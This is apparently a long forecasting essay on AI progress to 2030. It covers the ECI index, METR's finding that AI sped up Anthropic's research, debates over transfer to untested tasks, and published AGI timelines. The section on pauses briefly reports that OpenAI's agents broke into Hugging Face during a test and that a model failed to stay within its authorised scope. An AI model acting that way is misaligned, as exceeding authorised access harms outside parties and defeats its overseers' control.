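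His evidence is a reason to doubt that a doubling on the AECI means a doubling everywhere. It doesn't contradict METR's result, because it hardly covers Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. Four months is also a short period, and the extrapolations he criticises go well beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably. If Anthropic published success rates on the research its staff give Claude, outsiders could see whether its progress on real work had doubled too.

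### How twelve times can become twice

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR found. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

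In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample and to the questions' coarseness and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. The newer polls also don't match the AECI trend. If they tracked research progress, the pace should have doubled again within a few months, a change large enough to stand out on the AECI, but METR describes the whole year with a single slope.

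Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, progress might only have doubled. The table below traces the speed-up from a single task to the company's results, using invented but reasonable assumptions.

| Stage | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can do | AI makes them 12 times as fast | 12 times |
| All of a researcher's work | AI can do 80% of it | 3.8 times |
| Algorithmic progress | More effort has diminishing returns (λ = 0.7) | 2.5 times |
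| Capability | Algorithms supplied 7 of 15 points a year | 1.7 times |

The second row applies Amdahl's law, and the third uses λ from the growth model. In the last row, faster algorithmic progress adds about 18 points a year instead of 7, and training compute still adds 8, for a total of 26. The table leaves out delays while researchers wait for chips, which would lower the result further. The table doesn't independently support METR's estimate, because changing the 80% figure would change every row below the first. If AI could do only half of the work, capability would grow about 1.3 times as fast.

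The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code the company merges into its products. But if writing code used to take a fifth of a researcher's week, handing all of it to Claude would make the researcher only 1.25 times as fast.

Output per person is more informative. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone must therefore make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity can rise much less than the amount of code. In a simple model where coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work and extra code has diminishing value, eight times as much code doubles total output (8^(1/3) = 2).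 If coding accounts for only a fifth, output rises by a factor of about 1.5. Some of the extra code may also go into tools or charts that nobody would have bothered to make before.

Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. In September 2026, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from this data that Claude will lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation relies on only six months of growth, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The first 26% of the work was probably also the easiest to hand over to Claude. Anthropic told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous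 contributions would soon matter more.

Counting finished discoveries avoids most of these problems, because each discovery counts once however much code or effort went into it. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, uses public records to count discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Public records are good for finding broad effects of AI on research but much less suited to measuring what happens inside Anthropic, because a company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret. Counts also give a minor bug the same weight as a major theorem unless they are adjusted for importance.

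Of these measures, the AECI comes closest to what we need for forecasting, because it scores the models that the research produced. The other figures mainly help explain why it rose. If a company's staff reported no benefit from AI, AI-driven acceleration there would be unlikely, but a poll result of 12 instead of 6 wouldn't justify doubling the forecast.

### A steeper line or a rising rate

METR's result is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has become faster, but much weaker evidence that the rate is still rising, because different paths can lead to the same total gain after a year. The table compares two paths that start at 15 points a year and gain 29 points by October 2026. On the first, the rate jumps immediately to 29 points a year and stays there. On the second, it climbs steadily, reaching 43 points a year by the end.

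| Points gained | October 2025 to April 2026 | April to October 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper line | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 11 | 18 | 25 |

The paths are only 3.5 points apart in April 2026, and they meet again six months later. A single model's ECI score can easily be wrong by 3.5 points, so the past year's scores can't distinguish the two paths with much confidence. Scores from the next six months could, because the paths would be more than 10 points apart by April 2027, provided that Anthropic or an evaluator publishes scores for the internal models. With scores for released models alone, it would take longer to tell the paths apart.

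A steeper line would still be a significant finding, because sustaining it might require growing help from AI. In the growth model, a single increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose algorithms were improving threefold a year and a one-time boost made them improve three times as fast. With β at 1, most of the boost would be gone within a year, leaving progress only 1.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic would stay on the steeper line only if its models kept increasing its research effort, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly than this example assumes.

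METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It found no significant bottlenecks, but this finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR isn't confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even so, the assessment supports raising the probability of explosive progress.

The evidence covers one year at one company and most of it is not public, so it is too weak to replace the baseline of 15 points a year. But it justifies adding a scenario between the baseline and an explosion, in which the best released models gain about 20 points a year without accelerating further. That rate is close to both METR's estimate for all developers and the recent pace of released models. It would put the ECI about 21 points above the baseline by the end of 2030, enough to offset the worst cases for compute and data combined.

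## Going from an index to all cognitive tasks

The ECI could rise by 15 points every year without AI moving steadily towards superhuman performance on all cognitive tasks. The index averages over benchmarks, but "all cognitive tasks" includes the hardest ones and those that no benchmark covers.

### A straight line through a bell curve

The example below is invented, apart from its starting score and growth rate. Suppose every cognitive task had a difficulty on the ECI's scale, and these difficulties followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 25. About two-thirds of tasks would lie between 145 and 195. AI ability starts at 167, GPT-6 Astra's score, and rises by 15 points a year. AI masters a task when its ability reaches the task's difficulty, which under the ECI's formula gives it an even chance of success. After t years, the share of tasks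 mastered is

Φ((167 + 15t − 170) / 25),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean.

| Year | Ability | Tasks mastered | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 137 | 9% | |
| 0 | 167 | 45% | 36 points |
| 2 | 197 | 86% | 41 points |
| 4 | 227 | 99% | 13 points |
| 6 | 257 | 99.97% | 1 point |

Ability rises by 30 points from each row to the next, but progress measured by the number of tasks speeds up and then almost stops. Of 1,000 tasks, 548 remain at the start, 140 after two years and 11 after four.

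AI becomes able to do whole jobs later than single tasks, and the share of jobs it can do rises more abruptly. If each job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random, AI can do all the tasks in only 5% of jobs at year 2, but in about 80% at year 4.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Raising it to 99% takes about 33 more ECI points, or a little over two years, assuming the METR steepness of 0.7 used earlier and five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon.

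The dates depend heavily on how much task difficulty varies, which nobody has measured. If its standard deviation were 50 instead of 25, AI would master 87% of tasks after four years and need eight years to reach 99%.

The closest real data come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which experienced workers rated AI answers to thousands of typical job tasks. Success depended fairly little on how long a task takes a person, so AI was improving on short and long tasks together instead of mastering the short ones first. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The study's extrapolation of this trend gives success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. At the same pace, reaching 99% would take another four to ten years. Even 99% would only mean that nearly all answers met the workers' minimum standard for usable work, which is a much lower bar than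 superhuman performance.

### Better than whom?

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a test, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at its 2010 level because better tools make people more capable. Otherwise the standard would keep rising, to the point where people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one first.

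The Government Office for Science has a standard between these two, which requires AI to outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The next table extends the invented example to compare the three standards. The original difficulties are now the ability needed to match a typical person. Beating the best expert is assumed to take 30 more points on every task, and beating a large group of experts 60 more.

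| Standard | Years to reach half of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks | 99.9% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| The best expert | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| A large group of experts | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Two forecasters who agree on the ECI's whole path could still give dates eight years apart if one means matching typical people at half of tasks and the other means beating groups of experts at 99% of tasks.

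This example gives no date for "all tasks without exception", because a normal distribution has no hardest task. In practice, a single task that AI couldn't do would refute the claim that it can do all of them, and somebody could always propose another task. This is a good reason to forecast "virtually all tasks" and state a percentage.

It also matters how AI outperforms people. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between doing human tasks faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, and doing kinds of intellectual tasks that people can't do. Language models already take in several books in seconds, so they are superhuman in the first sense at some things. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so AI won't pass the human level at every task on the same date.

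### Strengths and gaps in 2026

The OECD's nine capability indicators are useful because they score abilities separately. As of late 2024, the best systems scored 3 out of 5 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory. They scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and the two robotic abilities. In the Progress Continues scenario, problem solving and metacognition reach 4 by 2030, but social interaction reaches only 3.

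A score of 2 for problem solving is out of date, at least in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. AI has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. In all of this work, a program can test the answer.

The evidence is less one-sided for ordinary professional work. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which expert graders rated AI output as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. The tasks came from 44 occupations, but each was digital and precisely specified, so the test left out the work of deciding what to do.

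**Continual learning.** The indicator for knowledge, learning and memory is an average that hides a gap. Hobbs and colleagues point out that its score of 3 covers both excellent information retrieval and almost no continual learning. Periodic retraining is only a partial remedy because it can make a model forget behaviour it had learned, according to the Government Office for Science.

**Open-ended judgement.** *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code persisting with a bad strategy, whereas a student would change course after a poor grade. The paper acknowledges that developers may soon fix that example. But Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

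**Long projects.** *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those figures are from 2025 and understate what current agents can do. AI has since translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks, according to Genewein and colleagues. Yet in June 2026, agents completed none of the longest office tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Length is evidently less of an obstacle when an agent can keep checking its work against a program that already runs.

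**Social tasks.** *Cognitive Dark Matter* also lists understanding other people's minds and feelings among the abilities AI lacks. Even in its scenario where progress slows, the Government Office for Science expects AI to deal with people on a user's behalf by 2030, but it expects skilled humans to remain better at negotiating and building relationships.

A gap in one ability can hold back others. In an OECD variant called Forgetful AI, memory stays at 3 while most other abilities improve as in Progress Continues. Social interaction then reaches 2 instead of 3, and problem solving reaches 3 instead of 4, because both depend on remembering people and context.

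Performance can also be uneven within a single kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a success into a failure, so a model with very good average performance can still be hard to use. More compute doesn't always help. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites cases in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks and longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

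A profile of abilities is therefore more useful than a single score for a forecast about all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing general intelligence into ten faculties and comparing AI with people on each. It also proposes keeping the test tasks out of training, so that a high score couldn't come from practising the test.

### Reed's argument from practice

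Some people expect these gaps to close soon after AI takes over AI research, because automated researchers could then work on everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that they couldn't close the gaps from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If an isolated AI improved its successors against benchmarks, their scores would rise, but the gains might not carry over to work outside the lab.

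He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure. He thinks developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if training on some tasks taught models to do most others.

Reed thinks models have little to practise on outside coding because records of people at work are lacking. He compares learning from descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Even if models learned more from each example, that wouldn't help if no relevant examples existed.

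Reed doubts that simulation can supply them. Suppose Claude 8 designs a training method to make Claude 9 better at running a restaurant. Without real restaurants, Claude 8 can only check the result against a test of restaurant management, and Claude 9 may have improved only at the test. Some of the information also doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only when somebody offers it. Reed therefore expects superintelligence in most fields to depend on companies putting AI to work throughout the economy, which takes time and money.

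One objection is that AI researchers could invent continual learning, which would let their successors learn any job on arrival. Reed answers that the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. He was still making this case in August 2026, when he recorded a narration of the essay. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess and that RL may generalise better than he thinks.

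### The reply from general learning

People learn new jobs without needing a week of engineering to fix each mistake, so a system with a similar general ability to learn could fill gaps in its own abilities. A commenter on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's blog, argues that many AI abilities already come from generalising fairly far beyond the training data, and expects this to continue. A reader of Reed's essay adds that generalisation can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen small models memorise their examples for a long time, then abruptly learn the underlying rule, an effect called grokking. Nobody knows whether something similar would happen across whole fields of work.

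Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could let AI rapidly overtake human experts in most fields. AI research gives fast feedback, since agents can make a change and measure whether it helped, and this research could produce methods that need less data in other fields. But they partly agree with Reed. They say progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow and costly experiments, and AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general.

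Much of the disagreement is about transfer, meaning how much a gain on tasks with good feedback also improves performance on other tasks. The next table adds transfer to the invented example. It assumes that 80% of tasks have good feedback, that ability on those tasks rises by 15 points a year, and that starting ability and the spread of difficulties are the same for both groups.

| Transfer to the other 20% of tasks | Yearly gain on those tasks | All tasks mastered after four years | Years to reach 99% |
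|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 88% | Never |
| One third | 5 points | 94% | 8.8 |
| Two thirds | 10 points | 98% | 4.8 |
| Full | 15 points | 99% | 4.1 |

An index built only from tasks with good feedback would look the same in all four cases. The share of tasks mastered after four years differs by only 11 percentage points, but the time needed to reach 99% ranges from about four years to never.

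Transfer is probably partial. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reasoning training seem to generalise less than gains from pretraining, which supports Reed's argument. But AI companies, unlike his isolated data centre, have contact with many users. ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Genewein and colleagues note that copies of a model can share what they learn, so one copy's experience in a restaurant could in principle improve all the others. However, conversations with users often don't show whether the advice worked, so companies would still have to collect results from real jobs.

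Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to expect the last tasks to take much longer than the ECI suggests, but not to lower a forecast of the ECI itself. Comparing progress on automatically scored and expert-graded work, the earlier check for data limits, would also help show how much transfer there is.

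## Stating a forecast for 2030 and checking it

The simplest forecast for 2030 extends one measurement at a constant pace. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. The end of 2030 is 57 months later, so a horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every d months will reach

16 × 2^(57/d) hours.

If it doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it will reach about 4,500 hours, or a little over two working years. If it doubles every four months, as it has more recently, it will reach about 310,000 hours, or 155 working years.

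The second figure can't be taken literally, because it adds 14 doublings to a measurement that was already at the limit of METR's tasks and assumes that the pace holds after growth in compute has probably slowed. It also doesn't describe one person's work. A job of 155 working years would go to a team, and the hours it took would depend on the team's size and how much time its members spent in meetings. At most, the figure means that the length of a well-specified software task would no longer stop AI from completing it.

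### What the OECD scenario requires

In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, AI does month-long professional tasks in 2030. For software, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, doubling it every seven months. That gives roughly 140 hours by mid-2030, a little less than a working month of 167 hours.

The best models are already ahead of that path, which had reached only 52 minutes by March 2026. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, it was four hours and would have to double every 10 or 11 months to reach a working month by the end of 2030. If the ratio was a tenth, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was 1.6 hours and would have to double every eight or nine months. A doubling time of about ten months is therefore roughly enough. That is less than half the recent pace, so "Progress Continues" now describes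 a marked slowdown in software.

The definition of a month matters here. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at 43,830 minutes because they think the measure breaks down for longer tasks. They call this limit roughly a month, but it counts every hour of a calendar month, day and night, or 730 hours. To reach 730 hours by the end of 2030, the 80% horizon would have to double about every seven months. The scenario also covers office work, where agents were still failing tasks a few hours long in June 2026.

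### Adding up the drivers

The ECI is more convenient for combining the drivers, because the effect of each one can be stated in points. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. At 15 points a year, the record reaches 201 at the end of 2028. If slower growth in research compute then cuts the pace to 11 points a year, it reaches 223 at the end of 2030, and a moderate shortage of text lowers that to 221. (Starting from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November would add four or five points, if the two scores are comparable.)

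The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column uses the rule that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Applying that rule at this level is an extrapolation.

| Assumption changed | ECI at the end of 2030 | Difference | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 221 | | |
| Research compute grows only 2.5-fold a year from 2027 | 209 | −12 | 5 times shorter |
| The RL gain ends, and the pace falls to 9 points a year in 2027 | 200 | −21 | 18 times shorter |
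| Only 10% of web text is usable and data improves half as fast | 214 | −7 | 2.6 times shorter |
| The pace is 20 points a year until compute slows | 239 | +18 | 12 times longer |
| Feedback triples the growth of effective compute for one year | 251 | +30 | 64 times longer |

Stronger feedback changes the forecast most, raising it even though the table allows for only one year of it. The end of the RL gain lowers the forecast most, because it would take effect in 2027 and reduce every later year. A tighter data limit has the smallest effect, at least on the ECI. If all three unfavourable assumptions held, the record would still reach about 186. That rise would be larger than the one from GPT-5 to Astra, but it would take four years instead of one.

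Other models are just as sensitive to acceleration, so estimating the other drivers more carefully can't make up for not knowing it. Progress Accelerates, by Hobbs and colleagues, assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure the paper calls relatively arbitrary. With 30%, its scenario arrives in 2027, and with 3% it arrives in 2034. A critique on Longterm Wiki finds that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

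The newest evidence on feedback is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a report with richer data that OpenAI released later in November. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, or its speed-up may have causes that OpenAI doesn't share. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't assume that progress across the whole field has doubled in speed because one company's has.

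### Pauses, laws, money and chips

All these projections assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress and that no outside shock does so. Neither assumption is safe, and past trends provide little evidence about either.

The pauses of 2026 were short. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and OpenAI then stopped part of its RL training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At 15 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, too little to notice. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. But OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end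 of November.

A pause by one company hardly affects the best available model if its rivals continue. If every leading developer stopped for a year before 2029, the loss would be up to 15 points, which is more than the loss in the worst data case. The loss would be smaller if researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause.

Companies have begun to discuss how such a slowdown might work. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. thezvi's *AI #197* describes a second essay by Dario Amodei on pacing AI development, with five proposals for legislation. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.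 It would show how fast pretraining is improving, but a company could keep perplexity constant and still make large gains through RL.

Regulation has been slower. The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have regular outside audits, but Transformer wrote in June that it was unlikely to pass, because House Democrats planned to oppose it and Republican leaders were sceptical. Audits would probably delay releases more than research. A three-month review of every model would keep the best released score about 4 points lower than it would otherwise be, but that gap wouldn't grow.

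Loss of funding could do more damage. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that the stock market fell so far in late November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as the head of Nvidia. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier models already bring in over $100 billion a year, so companies could pay for a $10 billion training run without new investors. But they couldn't keep tripling or quadrupling their compute that way for long. The row with 2.5-fold compute growth from 2027 reasonably represents a mild funding shortage, and a crash would be worse.

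A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, is probably the most severe of these risks. Existing chips would keep working, but research compute would almost stop growing. Two years without new chips would reduce progress by up to 30 ECI points if algorithmic progress depended entirely on that growth, but by only 14 to 18 if it didn't depend on it at all, because algorithms would still add 6 to 8 points a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends treating AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a Taiwan crisis, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

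Nearly all of these events would lower the forecast, so a forecaster should state whether the forecast assumes that none of them happens. An unconditional forecast requires a separate estimate of their probability.

### What the published forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, updated its forecasts in November 2026 after METR's assessment, and thezvi quotes the results. Two of its milestones are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

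The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, most recently in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. The table also includes 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
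| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | Above 50% by 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

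The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' estimated chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%.

Forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone moved the answer by 10 to 15 years.

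But most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table reflects a real disagreement, chiefly about whether using AI to improve AI will make progress accelerate sharply. The AI Futures Project requires parity with top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and still gives a date two decades earlier. Definitions do explain some of the gap, because the institute's "every" job is stricter than "virtually all" tasks, and the last few could take years.

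Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, made a different kind of prediction, about harm. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. He gave no percentage, so no outcome by May 2027 could show that the prediction was badly calibrated. Mother Jones adds that even most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely to be years away than months.

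The opinions of Christiano and the AI Futures Project aren't independent either. Both belong to a small community, and the project calls METR's report its single biggest source of evidence. thezvi, usually one of the more alarmed commentators, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that others are overreacting.

### How one such date comes about

The AI Futures Project published a simple version of its method in August 2026. It dates the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Coding uplift, u, is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u − 1 grows exponentially and doubles every T months, the time until uplift reaches a target U is

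T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Reaching the target takes log₂ 19, or a little over four, doublings, which gives a date of spring 2028. But he considers 1.04 a rough lower bound for present uplift, based on a METR study, and starting there, the same formula gives spring 2030. Different estimates of how much AI helps programmers now can therefore move the forecast by two years, even when the assumptions about the future are the same.

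The project also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. The project concedes that its staff may have been unconsciously biased towards the dates they already believed.

### How earlier forecasts have done

AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it as gradual improvement in agents through 2026, an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. In February 2026 the project judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in its own scenario, and in August it put the figure at 70% to 90%.

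The average combines predictions that fared very differently. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the increase in AI's help with research was only 17% of the prediction. The project replies that it has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which makes later progress look worse. Revenue was at 80% when Second Thoughts wrote, and one of the scenario's authors answered that it had since overtaken the prediction. Some political predictions failed. China hadn't merged its AI projects by August, and a survey measure of public attention to AI hadn't risen.

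Then, in November, the project concluded from METR's assessment that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Research is unlikely to have sped up that much since August, but the evidence had changed. The speedup is evidently so hard to measure that a grade based on it means little.

The project's dates have also moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed. Forecasts should change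 with new evidence, but changes this large suggest that the ranges around the dates were too narrow.

More cautious forecasts have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but Astra had saturated even the hardest tier by September 2026. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

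Anthropic seems to have made the opposite mistake, predicting too much too soon. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. That no longer sounds absurd in mathematics, since thezvi reports that Claude and an Anthropic mathematician have proved the Riemann hypothesis. But no comparable result is public in most other disciplines, and little time is left before early 2027.

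Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate test results and to expect similar abilities elsewhere sooner than they appeared. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show how large these errors usually are, so the tendency can't be used to correct a forecast by a set amount. It is still a reason to extend the ECI forecast range further above 221 than below it, and to be more cautious about predicting the automation of whole professions.

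If no pause or chip shortage lasts longer than six months, a reasonable forecast is a 55% chance that the ECI record at the end of 2030 is between 200 and 240, a 25% chance that it is higher and a 20% chance that it is lower. A record above 240 could result from an explosion or from a long period of merely faster progress. The exact percentages are debatable, but a forecaster who gives less than 10% to either the higher or the lower outcome is more confident than the evidence justifies.

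### What to watch until the end of 2027

The sceptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027 and won't have fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over that research by then, so at least one of these forecasts should look clearly wrong.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would mean forecasts of slow progress need revising. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, which it arguably did when it translated Bun's 500,000 lines of code. The other is AI automating more than half of AI research. The nearest public measure of this is Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads, which was 26% in August.

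| Observation | Favours slowing | Favours steady progress | Favours an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the ECI record during 2027, on one edition of the index | Under 10 points | 12 to 20 points | Over 30 points, mostly in the second half |
| Pace of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Back to about 15 points a year | Close to 29 points a year | Over 40 points a year and rising |
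| OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real research work | Hardly grows | Doubles at a constant pace | Doubles faster each time |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Levels off below 50% | Passes 50%, but people still choose the projects | Nearly all, including the choice of projects |
| Growth in leading developers' research compute | Under 2.5-fold a year | Three- to fourfold a year | Progress accelerates even if this growth doesn't |

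Outsiders may be able to fill in the rows about internal work, because Anthropic has promised six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. A result that falls between two columns should barely change the probabilities. If the leading companies pause for several months, the first two rows will look like a slowdown even if the technology could have kept improving at the same pace, so the record should include the length of any pause next to the scores.
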